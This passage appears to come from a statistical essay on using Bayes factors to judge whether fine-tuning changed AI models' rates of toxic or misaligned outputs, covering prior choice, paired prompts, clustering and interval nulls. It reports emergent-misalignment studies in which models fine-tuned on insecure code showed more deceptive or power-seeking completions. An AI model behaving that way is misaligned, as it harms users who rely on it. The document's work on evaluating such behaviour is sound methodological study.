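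In a large evaluation, switching from the difference scale to another scale multiplies the plain ratio by roughly 6θ(1 − θ) for the log odds ratio, 2θ for the ratio of rates and 2(1 − θ) for headroom, where θ is the pooled rate. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the EMERGE models, had an overall misalignment rate of 13.5% before fine-tuning and 13.7% after. At that rate, the headroom scale would multiply the support for "no change" by 1.7. At a rate of 70%, like the highest base rates for deception, the multiplier would be 0.6. Comparing Bayes factors across behaviours on the headroom scale would therefore make rare behaviours look more stable than common ones, even if the data were equally informative about both.

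The choice of scale can also exaggerate the evidence for a change. For Phi-3.5-mini, the BF10 of 35 becomes 19 on the headroom scale, 120 on the log-odds scale and 340 for the ratio of rates. All four values support a change, but a developer could report whichever one they preferred after seeing the data.

This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox again. According to *An encompassing prior generalization of the Savage-Dickey density ratio*, tests of exact equality are vulnerable to it, and the consequences "warrant careful consideration". Here the Verdinelli–Wasserman correction removes it. Suppose the developer intended a uniform prior for the common rate. Testing on the log-odds scale instead implies a density of 6θ(1 − θ), so the correction factor is the average of 1 / [6θ(1 − θ)] over the posterior for the common rate. That average is about 2.9, and 16.5 × 2.9 is 48. The correction factor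 is 8.2 for the ratio of rates and 0.53 for headroom, and both also give 48.

### Where Jeffreys priors break the ratio

The Jeffreys prior is a popular alternative to the uniform prior. For a single rate it is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Its advantage is that it describes the same beliefs whether the analyst works with rates or log odds. It may also seem more suitable for rare behaviours, since it gives a 14% probability to rates below 5%, compared with 5% under the uniform prior.

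If both rates have independent Jeffreys priors, however, the plain Savage–Dickey ratio for the difference in rates fails completely. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, give the prior density of δ at zero for two independent Beta(a, a) priors:

p(δ = 0) = B(2a − 1, 2a − 1) / B(a, a)²

where B is the beta function. For the uniform prior, a = 1 and the density is 1. The formula requires 2a > 1. When a = 1/2, the density at zero is the integral of 1 / [π²θ(1 − θ)] from 0 to 1, which is infinite.

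The posterior density at zero is finite once the data include at least one toxic output and one harmless one, so the ratio is a finite number divided by infinity, which is 0. A ratio of 0 would mean unlimited evidence of a change, even if the two AI models had produced identical counts.

The Bayes factor itself is still well defined, and for the Llama-2-7B counts the ratio of marginal likelihoods is 36 if the null model's common rate also has a Jeffreys prior. The Savage–Dickey shortcut fails because the prior it implies for the common rate is proportional to 1 / [θ(1 − θ)], which is not a probability distribution because its integral is infinite. The correction factor does not fix this, because applying it would mean multiplying zero by infinity.

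The problem disappears on the log-odds scale, where the prior density at zero is 1/π², or about 0.10, and the plain ratio is 27. The implied prior for the common rate is now uniform, and correcting it to a Jeffreys prior multiplies the ratio by 1.34, giving 36. The ratio of rates and the share of headroom both fail as the difference does, because their strips taper at only one end of the diagonal and the density is infinite at the other end.

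This error is easy to miss because the prior density rises towards infinity very slowly. An analyst who estimated it by counting prior draws within one percentage point of zero would get about 1.4. Narrowing the window to a tenth of a point would give about 1.9. Neither estimate looks suspicious, and they lead to Bayes factors of about 34 and 26 for the Llama-2-7B counts. The Bayes factor would keep falling towards zero as the window narrowed further.

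This problem may affect the Bayes factors in *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (Wen and Li, 2026). The paper analyses medical data from paired body parts, and one example compares improvement in patients' forearms after collagen or a placebo. For a difference of zero, it reports Savage–Dickey Bayes factors of 1.41 with a uniform prior, 1.26 with a Jeffreys prior and 1.25 with a reference prior, another standard choice meant to add little information. The reference prior gives each group's rate, after a rescaling, an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, so the prior density at zero difference is infinite. The Jeffreys prior has a slightly different form, but its density there is also infinite. The exact ratio would be 0 in both cases, so the published values presumably come from a numerical approximation. The paper's practical conclusion, that the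 trial gives little evidence either way, still seems right, because the uniform prior doesn't have this problem and gives 1.41.

### A prior on the log odds ratio

Correcting for the scale brings every Llama-2-7B figure under the uniform priors back to 48, but the full model remains a weak competitor because the change in toxicity rate expected under its priors is still very large. Dablander and colleagues instead recommend putting a prior directly on the size of the change.

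Their preferred test, which Kass and Vaidyanathan proposed in 1992, uses the log odds ratio and the average of the two log odds as its parameters. Each has an independent normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The null model keeps the same prior for the average and fixes the log odds ratio at zero. Because the priors are independent, the Savage–Dickey ratio on this scale needs no correction.

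Under this prior, learning one rate provides information about the other. If the base model's rate is 6.25%, the fine-tuned model's rate lies between about 3% and 53% with 95% probability. That range is still very wide, but it is narrower than the 2.5% to 97.5% given by the independent uniform prior.

For the Llama-2-7B counts, BF01 falls from 48 to about 7. For the evaluation with 240 prompts, it falls from 18 to just under 3, which is weak evidence by the usual labels. These figures fit much better with what the two evaluations could have detected. The Gemma-2-2B-IT counts remain overwhelming evidence of a change.

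Dablander and colleagues compared the two tests on 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which Hoekstra and colleagues had analysed with the uniform default. The median BF01 was 12.30 with independent uniform priors and 4.79 with the log-odds test. The gap was largest when both proportions were close to 0 or 1. In a trial of two vaccines against human papillomavirus, the uniform priors gave Bayes factors of around 100 for equal efficacy on several outcomes, while those from the log-odds test never exceeded 10.

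Their simulated examples show the pattern more clearly. With no events in either of two groups of 100, BF01 is 50.75 under the uniform priors and 1.40 under the log-odds test. With 50 events in each group, the figures are 5.70 and 3.67. Two zeros are therefore much stronger evidence of equality than two rates of 50% under the uniform priors, but weaker evidence under the log-odds test.

The two tests can support opposite conclusions. In a large study of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people taking a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 taking aspirin. The test with uniform priors gives a BF01 of 19.78, in favour of no effect, while the log-odds test gives a BF10 of 5.36, in favour of an effect. The drop from 0.24% to 0.09% is tiny compared with the differences that are typical under uniform priors, so the null model predicts the data better than the full model does. Evaluations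 of rare but serious AI behaviours also compare very low rates, so the uniform default could show apparent support for "no change" even if fine-tuning had doubled the rate of such a behaviour.

The paper's headline examples include a trial of two ways of managing high blood pressure in pregnancy, with 15 losses among 493 women in one group and 13 among 488 in the other. Dablander and colleagues give Bayes factors of 12.30 and 1.17 for this trial, but the first figure may be a mistake. The closed form gives 35 for those counts, and 12.30 is also the median they report for all 39 tests. This does not affect the general pattern, which the closed form reproduces for the simulated examples.

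Dablander and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to the logit transformation rather than to the link between the two rates, which only the log-odds prior has. They built a prior on the plain rates in which the two were strongly correlated, and the support for the null still peaked at the extremes, as it does with independent uniform priors. A step from 5% to 10% is a larger move in log odds than a step from 50% to 55%, so a fixed prior on the log odds ratio implies smaller differences in rates when the rates are low.

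They argue that this is more sensible because the first step doubles the rate, while the second raises it by only a tenth. The argument is persuasive for toxicity rates, though fine-tuning can produce very large changes when the initial rate is low. Gemma-2-2B-IT's log odds ratio was 2.3, and the standard normal prior assigns a probability of only 2% to a change at least that large in either direction.

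The usual robustness check, which replaces the uniform prior on both rates with Beta(2,2), Beta(3,3) and so on, would not have revealed any of this. Dablander and colleagues tried priors up to Beta(5,5), and the support for the null stayed substantial for the trials with extreme proportions. They saw how much that support depended on the setup only when they changed the kind of prior. They also found that the two approaches gave very similar posterior estimates of the difference, and they suggest treating a sharp conflict between the estimates and the Bayes factor as a warning.

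### Writing down the null model first

A developer can avoid the dependence on scale by writing down the null model's prior for the common rate before choosing a scale for the change. With simple counts, the developer can then compute the two marginal likelihoods directly, without using a scale for the change at all.

The Savage–Dickey ratio becomes useful when the statistical model is too complicated for that. The developer then has to compare the prior they chose for the common rate with the one the ratio implies, which depends on how the change is measured. If the two rates have independent Beta(a, b) priors, the implied prior on the common rate is Beta(2a − 1, 2b − 1) for the difference, Beta(2a, 2b) for the log odds ratio, Beta(2a, 2b − 1) for the ratio of rates and Beta(2a − 1, 2b) for the share of headroom. If the developer wants the common rate to have the same beta prior as the separate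 rates, the chosen and implied priors match only when that prior is uniform and the change is measured as a difference. Otherwise, the plain ratio needs the correction, unless the developer gives the change its own independent prior, as the log-odds test does.

The null model's prior can affect the Bayes factor more than whether the two groups differ. Dablander and colleagues consider two groups of 50 with no events in either. The full model with independent uniform priors predicts these data seven times better than the null model from the log-odds test, even though the two groups have identical results. That null model predicts the data poorly because its normal prior on the log odds puts very little weight on common rates near zero.

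## Shared prompts, repeated outputs and training runs

The Bayes factor of 48 for Llama-2-7B was calculated as if all 4,800 outputs were independent. But both models answered the same 2,400 prompts, so the data are 2,400 pairs. This design is common because technical reports usually compare a base model with several fine-tuned versions of it, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) observes. Some evaluations also draw hundreds of outputs from each prompt, and many test only one training run. These choices affect how much evidence the outputs provide and which conclusions it supports.

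### Pairs that disagree

Only prompts that produce toxic output either before or after fine-tuning, but not both, bear on the direction of change, because every other prompt adds the same amount to both totals. Let b be the number that were toxic only before fine-tuning and c the number that were toxic only after. If the two rates are equal, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes/no data, from this fact.

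For a Bayes factor, the full model replaces the fair coin with one whose probability of heads, φ, has a uniform prior. Every value of b from 0 to b + c is then equally probable, which gives

BF01 = (b + c + 1) × C(b + c, b) / 2^(b + c)

Llama-2-7B went from 150 toxic outputs to 140, so b − c = 10. The table shows some of the ways this could have happened.

| Toxic both times | Only before (b) | Only after (c) | Bayes factor |
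|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 140 | BF01 = 11.5 |
| 95 | 55 | 45 | BF01 = 4.9 |
| 129 | 21 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 135 | 15 | 5 | BF10 = 3.2 |
| 137 | 13 | 3 | BF10 = 6.9 |
| 140 | 10 | 0 | BF10 = 93 |

The same two totals can therefore support either conclusion. Ten disagreements that all go the same way are like ten heads in a row from a fair coin, whereas 100 disagreements that split 55 to 45 are like an ordinary set of tosses.

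Hawkins and colleagues do not report the overlap, so we can't tell from their table which row is correct, but we can rule out the last one. Toxic outputs fell by 13 in total across four of the six groups of prompts (random, race, gender and age) and rose by 3 across the other two, so b must be at least 13 and c at least 3. The remaining rows range from moderate evidence of a change to fairly strong evidence of no change, and knowing b and c would be enough to choose between them.

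Pairing usually makes an evaluation more informative, because some prompts provoke bad outputs from both AI models and this shared effect cancels in the comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain on 40 comparisons between open AI models. At the median, the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test to detect the same gap.

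The paired Bayes factor depends only on the direction of the disagreements, not on how rare they are. If the verdicts had agreed on all 2,400 prompts, it would be exactly 1, meaning no evidence either way. Yet such data would show that the two rates are very close, since the disagreement rate would probably be below about 0.13%.

A test on the difference in rates does depend on how rare disagreements are. Suppose the full model treats every combination of the four proportions (toxic both times, neither time, only before, only after) as equally likely. Under this prior, φ is independent of the disagreement rate, so Dickey's condition holds and the Savage–Dickey ratio at φ = 1/2 gives the formula above. With 55 and 45 disagreements, that ratio is 4.9, but the uncorrected ratio for a zero difference in rates is 39. The difference equals the disagreement rate times 1 − 2φ, so fixing it at zero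 implies a null model that favours low disagreement rates, like the 4% in this example. Correcting for that implied prior gives 4.9 again. *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions* (2007), which develops Bayesian tests for paired data, examines the same issue. It holds the disagreements at five each way and plots the probability of the null against the total number of pairs.

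### An output, a rate or a kind of prompt

"Fine-tuning changed the behaviour" can mean that at least one output changed. At temperature 0, one differing output proves this, provided the base model gives the same output when run again. For Llama-2-7B, at least 16 verdicts changed, so no Bayes factor is needed to show this.

It can also mean that the rate changed. The rate certainly fell by ten outputs on the 2,400 prompts themselves. Kotawala points out that a hypothesis test makes sense only if the prompts are a sample from some larger population, because otherwise the gap is a known number. The paired Bayes factor therefore concerns the other prompts that Hawkins and colleagues might have drawn for the same mixture.

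Finally, the rate may have changed on some kinds of prompt but not on average. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* gives a possible example. The researchers fine-tuned small AI models on Bangladeshi law and used exact McNemar tests to compare each with its base model on bar exam questions. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, showed no detectable net gain. On the 2022 exam, its score in English with no law supplied fell from 32 to 23 out of 100, while its score in Bangla with sections of law found by keyword search rose from 16 to 21. A single Bayes factor on the combined score could favour no change even if the model had become worse for English-speaking users.

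Changes in opposite directions can also be noise. Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on Arabic left its average accuracy across six other languages unchanged, though accuracy fell two points in Maltese and rose two in Japanese. Even if only two of the 100 answers changed in each of those languages, both becoming wrong in Maltese and both becoming right in Japanese, the paired BF10 for each language would be just 1.3.

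### Eight questions, thousands of outputs

At temperatures above 0, a model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so researchers often sample it repeatedly. Repeated sampling is standard in research on emergent misalignment, where the original study's best-known results come from eight open-ended questions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) still uses those questions, with 25 outputs for each. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note that many emergent misalignment studies use about 50 prompts and some fewer than 10, and argue that such small sets undermine any claim beyond the prompts tested.

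Repeated outputs help to measure the rate on each question but provide little information about other questions. If m outputs come from each question and the correlation between outputs to the same question is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information. The table assumes ρ = 0.1.

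| Questions × outputs each | Total outputs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 25 | 200 | 59 |
| 8 × 100 | 800 | 73 |
| 8 × 300 | 2,400 | 78 |
| 240 × 3 | 720 | 600 |
| 2,400 × 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

With eight questions, the effective sample size can never exceed 8/0.1, or 80, however many outputs the researchers collect.

Treating repeated outputs from the same question as independent can reverse a conclusion. Suppose eight questions with 300 outputs each give 150 bad outputs before fine-tuning and 240 after. The two-rate formula with uniform priors gives a BF10 of about 1,700 for these counts. Scaled down to an effective sample of 78, the counts become about 5 and 8, and the formula gives a BF01 of 6.3 in favour of no change. This scaling is only a rough correction, but it shows that most of the apparent evidence came from repeating the same questions.

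In a before-and-after comparison, ρ should be the correlation of the paired differences. A question distorts the comparison if fine-tuning has an unusually large effect on it, but not if it provokes bad outputs equally often from both AI models. Even a small correlation can matter when the clusters are large. Kotawala tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of AI models, the differences had a within-subject correlation of only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5. The number of questions needed to detect the gap rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Among nine pairs of AI models adjacent in the ranking, the number with gaps too small to detect reliably rose from four to six.

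Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, re-examined emergent misalignment partly because of the eight questions. They object that the original researchers selected those questions afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave a misalignment rate of 6%, compared with 20% for the eight. Their replacement has 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power-seeking. Each AI model completed every sentence three times at temperature 1, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They compared AI models fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure content from that of fine-tuning in general.

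In their replication with GPT-4o, the copy trained on insecure code scored 11.7 percentage points lower for alignment on the original eight questions, 6.5 lower on the 48 and 13.4 lower on the new prompts. The choice of questions matters, but the gap was no smaller on the new prompts than on the original eight. Some of the new prompts also seem less neutral than the researchers intended, including "When peaceful methods fail completely, the next step is".

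The gap varied widely even among the original eight questions. It was 32.1 points when the AI model was asked for its wish and 2.1 points when a user complained about her husband. Treating the eight differences as the observations gives an average of 12.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 23. Treating the roughly 800 outputs as independent would make the estimate look far more precise. Neither calculation addresses the complaint about selection, because both assume that the questions are typical of the ones that matter.

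### A hierarchical statistical model

A hierarchical model represents this structure by giving each prompt its own rate and describing how the rates vary. The estimate for each prompt then draws partly on its own outputs and partly on those of other prompts, which is called partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also describes evaluation data hierarchically, with responses grouped under prompts and prompts under tasks.

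Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use a simple version for one AI model and clustered questions. Each cluster's rate is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall rate and d controls how similar the clusters are. The correlation within a cluster is 1/(d + 1), so the value of 0.1 used above corresponds to d = 9. In their simulations with up to 100 questions, only the Bayesian analysis that accounted for the clusters gave intervals that contained the true rate as often as intended at every sample size.

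A before-and-after comparison needs two effects for each prompt. For prompt i, with logit meaning the log odds of a bad output,

logit(base rate on prompt i) = α + u_i

logit(fine-tuned rate on prompt i) = α + u_i + β + v_i

α is the average log odds in the base model. The prompt effect u_i describes how much more or less often both AI models produce bad outputs on prompt i. β is the average change, and v_i is the extra change for prompt i. Both u_i and v_i have normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_u and σ_v.

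If β = 0 and σ_v = 0, fine-tuning did not change the rate on any prompt. If β = 0 but σ_v is above zero, the rate rose on some prompts and fell on others, with no average change in log odds. Giving β a prior that is independent of the other parameters satisfies Dickey's condition. To compute the Savage–Dickey ratio for β = 0, an analyst then only has to estimate the posterior density of β at zero, which can be done from posterior samples.

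That ratio keeps σ_v in the null model, so it tests only whether the average changed. Comparing the full model with one in which β and σ_v are both zero tests for any change, so it could give strong evidence of one even when the average stayed the same. van Doorn, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models*, reviewed seven expert commentaries on Bayes factors for hierarchical analyses and found that the experts often disagreed strongly about best practice, including how to choose priors and whether to average the data first.

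The overall rate can also change when the average change in log odds, β, is zero. Suppose every prompt has a base rate of 6.25%, and fine-tuning raises the log odds by 1 on half the prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other half. The rates become 15.3% and 2.4%, so the overall rate rises to 8.9%. A developer who cares about the overall number of bad outputs should compute that rate from the fitted statistical model as well as testing β.

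Estimating prompt-specific changes requires repeated outputs. One output per prompt yields four proportions that must add up to 1, so only three can vary independently, too few to determine the four parameters α, β, σ_u and σ_v. An analyst with data like those of Hawkins and colleagues could instead estimate a separate change for each group of prompts.

### One checkpoint or the training recipe

Fine-tuning involves random choices too, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of a LoRA add-on. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so a different seed produces a different checkpoint, or set of trained weights. Thousands of outputs from one checkpoint can show whether that checkpoint behaves differently from the base model, but not how much the result would vary if a developer repeated the same training recipe with different seeds.

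In the hierarchical statistical model, variation between training runs adds a term w_r to the fine-tuned log odds for run r. With a single run, the data depend only on the sum β + w_1, so a Bayes factor for "no change" applies only to that checkpoint. That is enough for a developer deciding whether to release the checkpoint, but a claim that a dataset or training method is harmless requires several runs.

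Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open AI models with two seeds. Only 2 models showed a significant loss of alignment on both seeds, and 3 more did on just one. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a difference of +0.33 points on the first seed (p = 0.057) and −0.37 on the second (p = 0.038), where positive values mean that training on insecure code made alignment worse. Evaluated separately, the two checkpoints would have suggested opposite directions of change.

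However, counting significant seeds is a crude summary. Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent because only one of its two differences was significant (+0.99, p = 0.051, and +2.06, p < 0.001), but both were positive and the first narrowly missed the threshold.

Two runs also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had differences of 3.06 and 4.42, with an average of 3.74. A standard 95% interval based on only these two differences extends from about −5 to +12, on a scale where no difference can exceed 10. Partial pooling can narrow the interval to between 2.9 and 4.6 if the variation between seeds is about the same for all 11 AI models with results on both seeds. That assumption is uncertain, since variation may be greater in AI models with larger effects.

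Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination of AI model and dataset in EMERGE. They calculated intervals by resampling the evaluation items, and state that these intervals leave out variation across training seeds. They also trained each harmful fine-tune and its benign control with the same seed, and argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain a difference between the two. Sharing a seed removes one source of variation, but the difference can still depend on which seed is used. Schreiber and Goldstein calculated each difference within a seed, and for several AI models the results still changed considerably from one seed to the other.

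It also matters what a paper's seeds control. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* reports three seeded runs per condition, but the seeds affect how the AI models sample answers, and each fine-tuned model comes from a single training run. The main score counts a question as correct only if all three answers are correct. This sensibly makes the question the unit of analysis, but it also favours consistency. An AI model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time gets credit only about half the time, so fine-tuning that made answers less variable could raise the score without raising average accuracy.

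## What counts as no change, and how large a change to expect

Every null model so far has fixed the change at exactly zero. But fine-tuning alters an AI model's weights, which shifts its output probabilities on almost every prompt. The base and fine-tuned rates could be exactly equal only if rises on some prompts happened to cancel falls on others. One objection is therefore that a Bayes factor in favour of "no change" supports a hypothesis already known to be false.

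In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) think it is rare, and perhaps impossible, for an exact value to describe a real null hypothesis. They give the example of testing whether vitamin C has no effect on the common cold. It surely has some effect, if only a minuscule one, and researchers want to know whether that effect is close to zero. Similarly, fine-tuning likely changes an AI system's behaviour at least slightly, and the useful question is whether the change is close to zero.

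They still defend testing the exact value. To test a small interval directly, an analyst has to choose its width and how to spread the prior probability inside it, and both are hard to judge. A point null avoids both choices, and it gives nearly the same Bayes factor if the data are too coarse to tell one end of the interval from the other. Berger and Delampady calculate that the error is at most about 10% when the whole interval is no wider than half the standard error (the typical sampling error of the estimate) and the full model's prior puts little probability inside it.

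For the 2,400-prompt evaluation of Llama-2-7B, the standard error of the change is 0.69 percentage points, so a null hypothesis of exactly zero change can approximate one of "within 0.17 points of zero". With 240 prompts, it could approximate "within 0.54 points". A developer who regards any change below one point as negligible could use this approximation only in evaluations of up to about 70 prompts. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) cites a result by Judith Rousseau that the approximation holds only if the interval is small enough for the sample size.

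In a large evaluation, a Bayes factor that tests against a change of exactly zero can strongly favour a change too small to matter. Suppose a developer used 240,000 prompts and estimated a rise of 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.07. If changes of around 3 points are typical, the Bayes factor favours a change by about 300 to 1. That is strong evidence against a change of exactly zero, but the rise is less than a third of the smallest change this developer would care about.

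### The spread of the prior

The 300 to 1 depends on the assumption that changes of around 3 points are typical. Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A General Approximation to Nested Bayes Factors with Informed Priors*, give a quick way to see how much such an assumption matters. They replace the likelihood of the tested parameter with a normal curve centred on the estimate, combine it with the prior, and take the Savage–Dickey ratio. If the change has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the result is

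BF01 = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)]

where s is the standard error and z is the estimated change divided by s. The square root is the prior's standard deviation divided by the posterior's, so it measures how much the data have narrowed the range of plausible changes. The exponential is a penalty for the distance between zero and the centre of the posterior.

For Llama-2-7B, s is 0.69 points and z is −0.61. The table also shows the hypothetical 240-prompt version and Phi-3.5-mini.

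| Prior spread τ (points) | Llama-2-7B, 2,400 prompts: BF01 | Llama-2-7B, 240 prompts: BF01 | Phi-3.5-mini, 2,400 prompts: BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 130 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 320 |
| 10 | 12 | 4.6 | 130 |
| 40 | 48 | 18 | 34 |

The Bayes factors in the last row almost exactly match those from independent uniform priors on the two rates. Those priors give "no change" the same density as a normal prior with a spread of 40 points, so using them in effect assumes that fine-tuning moves a toxicity rate by tens of points. The log-odds test, which gave a Bayes factor of about 7 for Llama-2-7B, used a prior that corresponds to a spread of about 6 points at this base rate.

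A poor choice of τ does more harm when the data favour no change. For Phi-3.5-mini, BF10 peaks when τ is close to the observed rise of 2.5 points, so a badly chosen τ can only weaken the case for a change. For Llama-2-7B, BF01 grows without limit as τ increases. An analyst who makes the prior very wide to be neutral will always end up supporting "no change". Berger and Delampady conclude that no choice of τ can be called objective.

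The formula also shows how large an evaluation has to be. With τ at 3 points and rates around 6%, even an exact tie gives a BF01 of only 4.5 with 2,400 prompts, and reaching 10 would take about 12,500 prompts. Pairing can reduce the number of prompts needed, and the formula works with a standard error from a paired or clustered analysis. If Llama-2-7B's verdicts disagreed on 100 prompts, split 55 to 45, s would fall to 0.42 points and BF01 at τ = 3 would be 4.5 instead of 3.8.

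Bartoš and Wagenmakers checked the approximation against slower, more exact methods. In a psychology replication, it gave a Bayes factor of 11.5, compared with 11.6 from the numerical solution. In a cancer trial with about 2,500 patients, it gave 63.2, compared with 61.8. It was less accurate early in the trial, when one group had 8 events and the other had 1. It is also less accurate when the estimate is far from zero. For Gemma-2-2B at τ = 40, it gives a BF10 of about 10^22, while the exact formula with uniform priors gives 10^25, though both values would lead to the same decision.

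When a behaviour is rare, a normal prior on the difference in rates can also give too much probability to impossible changes. Llama-2-7B's base rate was 6.25%, so its rate could not fall by more than 6.25 points, but a prior with τ = 10 puts 27% of its probability on larger falls. Truncating the prior to exclude them lowers BF01 from 12 to about 9. With τ = 3, only 2% of the prior probability is on impossible falls. Applying the formula to the log odds ratio avoids the problem.

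### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose an evaluation gives a z of 2.5. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if nothing had changed, is 0.012, so most researchers would report a significant change. With τ at 10 points and 2,400 outputs per AI model, BF01 is 0.65, which slightly favours a change. With the same z and τ but 240,000 outputs per AI model, BF01 is 6.4, which favours no change.

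This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) mentions a test of extrasensory perception in which the p-value was 0.003, but the Bayes factor favoured the null by 12 to 1.

The two evaluations have the same z but different estimated changes. With 2,400 outputs, a z of 2.5 means an estimated change of 1.7 points. With 240,000, the standard error is a tenth as large, so the estimate is only 0.17 points. In the formula, the exponential hardly changes, while the square root grows from 15 to 145. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the paradox to the ratio s/τ, often called the "Ockham factor" because it penalises a hypothesis for spreading its predictions widely. A full model whose prior allows for changes of around 10 points gives very little probability to a result as small as 0.17. The null model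 gives it more, even though the estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero.

*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) points out that z cannot stay fixed as the sample grows if the true value differs from the null. With 240,000 outputs, a true change of 1.7 points would give a z of about 25, and the Bayes factor would overwhelmingly favour a change.

The figure of 6.4 is the right answer if the developer wants to know whether the change is zero or of the size that τ describes, since 0.17 points is far closer to zero than to 10. If the developer wants to know whether the rate moved at all, a τ of 10 points is the wrong prior, because it gives small changes almost no weight. With τ at 0.16 points, the same data give a BF10 of 5.5. No other normal prior centred on zero gives a higher BF10 for a z of 2.5, so the evidence of some change is real but weaker than many readers would infer from a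 p-value of 0.012. To judge whether the change matters, the developer can use the 95% interval, which puts the rise in the rate between 0.04 and 0.31 points.

Robert also reads the paradox as a warning about vague priors. The square root depends only on the ratio of τ to s, so with z held fixed, making the prior ten times wider has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as much data. As the prior becomes infinitely wide, the Bayes factor favours the null whatever the data.

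Berger and Delampady doubt that the paradox matters much in practice. They argue that once a sample is large enough to produce it, the point null is no longer a reasonable approximation to the small interval that researchers had in mind.

### Testing a tolerance

A developer can instead test that interval directly. If changes of up to one point either way count as no change and τ is 3 points, the prior probability that the change lies within the tolerance is 0.26. The Llama-2-7B counts raise it to 0.80. Dividing 0.80 by 0.26 gives a Bayes factor of 3.1 for the interval null against the full model. This is the quotient from *An encompassing prior generalization of the Savage-Dickey density ratio*. It approaches the Savage–Dickey ratio of 3.8 as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

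This comparison, however, sets "within one point" against "any size at all", because the full model includes the interval. A developer more often wants to compare "within one point" with "more than one point". That Bayes factor is the posterior odds, 0.80 to 0.20, divided by the prior odds, 0.26 to 0.74, which comes to 11. The choice of alternative matters even more with a tolerance of two points. The posterior probability is then 0.99, but the prior probability was already 0.50, so the Bayes factor against the full model is 2.0, close to its maximum. Against changes of more than two points, it is about 120. A report that gives only "the Bayes factor for the interval null" is therefore ambiguous, because it doesn't state which alternative was used.

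A Bayes factor of 11 may also sound more reassuring than it should, because under the same prior there is still a 20% chance that Llama-2-7B's rate changed by more than a point. The model would also fail an equivalence test, the standard non-Bayesian way to show that an effect is negligible. That test requires the 90% confidence interval to lie inside the tolerance, and the interval here runs from −1.5 to +0.7 points. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, warn against treating the two kinds of result as interchangeable, since a Bayes factor favouring exactly zero does not show that a change is negligible, and passing an equivalence test does not show that it is zero. They also want researchers to choose and justify the tolerance before seeing the data. The audit by Richter and colleagues also takes a tolerance as an input.

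An interval null solves the problem of large samples. With 240,000 prompts and an estimated rise of 0.3 points, the posterior puts nearly all its probability within one point of zero, so more data strengthens the correct conclusion that the change is negligible. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that an interval null also avoids the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, because a single prior can cover both hypotheses.

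Using a tolerance does not make a small evaluation more informative. With 240 prompts, the Bayes factor for "within one point" against "more than one point" is only 2.1. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) gives the example of a blood pressure trial with 21 men, in which the Bayes factors for an effect outside the tolerance all fell between 1 and 1.4 over a range of prior widths.

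*Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) suggests accepting the null only if the *support region* contains zero and lies entirely within a tolerance fixed in advance. The support region is the set of values that the data have made more plausible by at least some factor, such as 3. The paper adds the tolerance because, with large samples, the data can support exactly zero while rejecting, by the same criterion, a value right next to it. If 240,000 outputs per AI model produced a tie, with τ at 10 points, the data would make zero 145 times as plausible as before and a change of 0.24 points only a third as plausible. For Llama-2-7B with τ at 3 points, the support region runs from −1.04 to +0.21, so it extends slightly beyond a tolerance of one point.

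### Priors that are zero at no change

Another response to the point-null objection is to redesign the full model. A normal prior centred on zero is highest at zero, so the full model gives the most weight to changes almost indistinguishable from no change. That makes it hard to get evidence for the null. A *non-local prior* is zero at the null value and rises on both sides, so the full model describes changes of noticeable size.

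One version multiplies a normal density by δ² and rescales it. The normal part needs a standard deviation of 1.73 points to match the overall spread of the earlier prior with τ = 3. The new prior then peaks at changes of about 2.4 points in either direction. Switching to it raises BF01 from 3.8 to 13 for Llama-2-7B, but only from 1.7 to 2.0 for the 240-prompt version. When two AI models tie in a large evaluation, using ten times as many prompts multiplies BF01 by about 3 under a normal prior and about 32 under this one.

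The plain Savage–Dickey ratio cannot produce these figures, because at δ = 0 it is 0/0.

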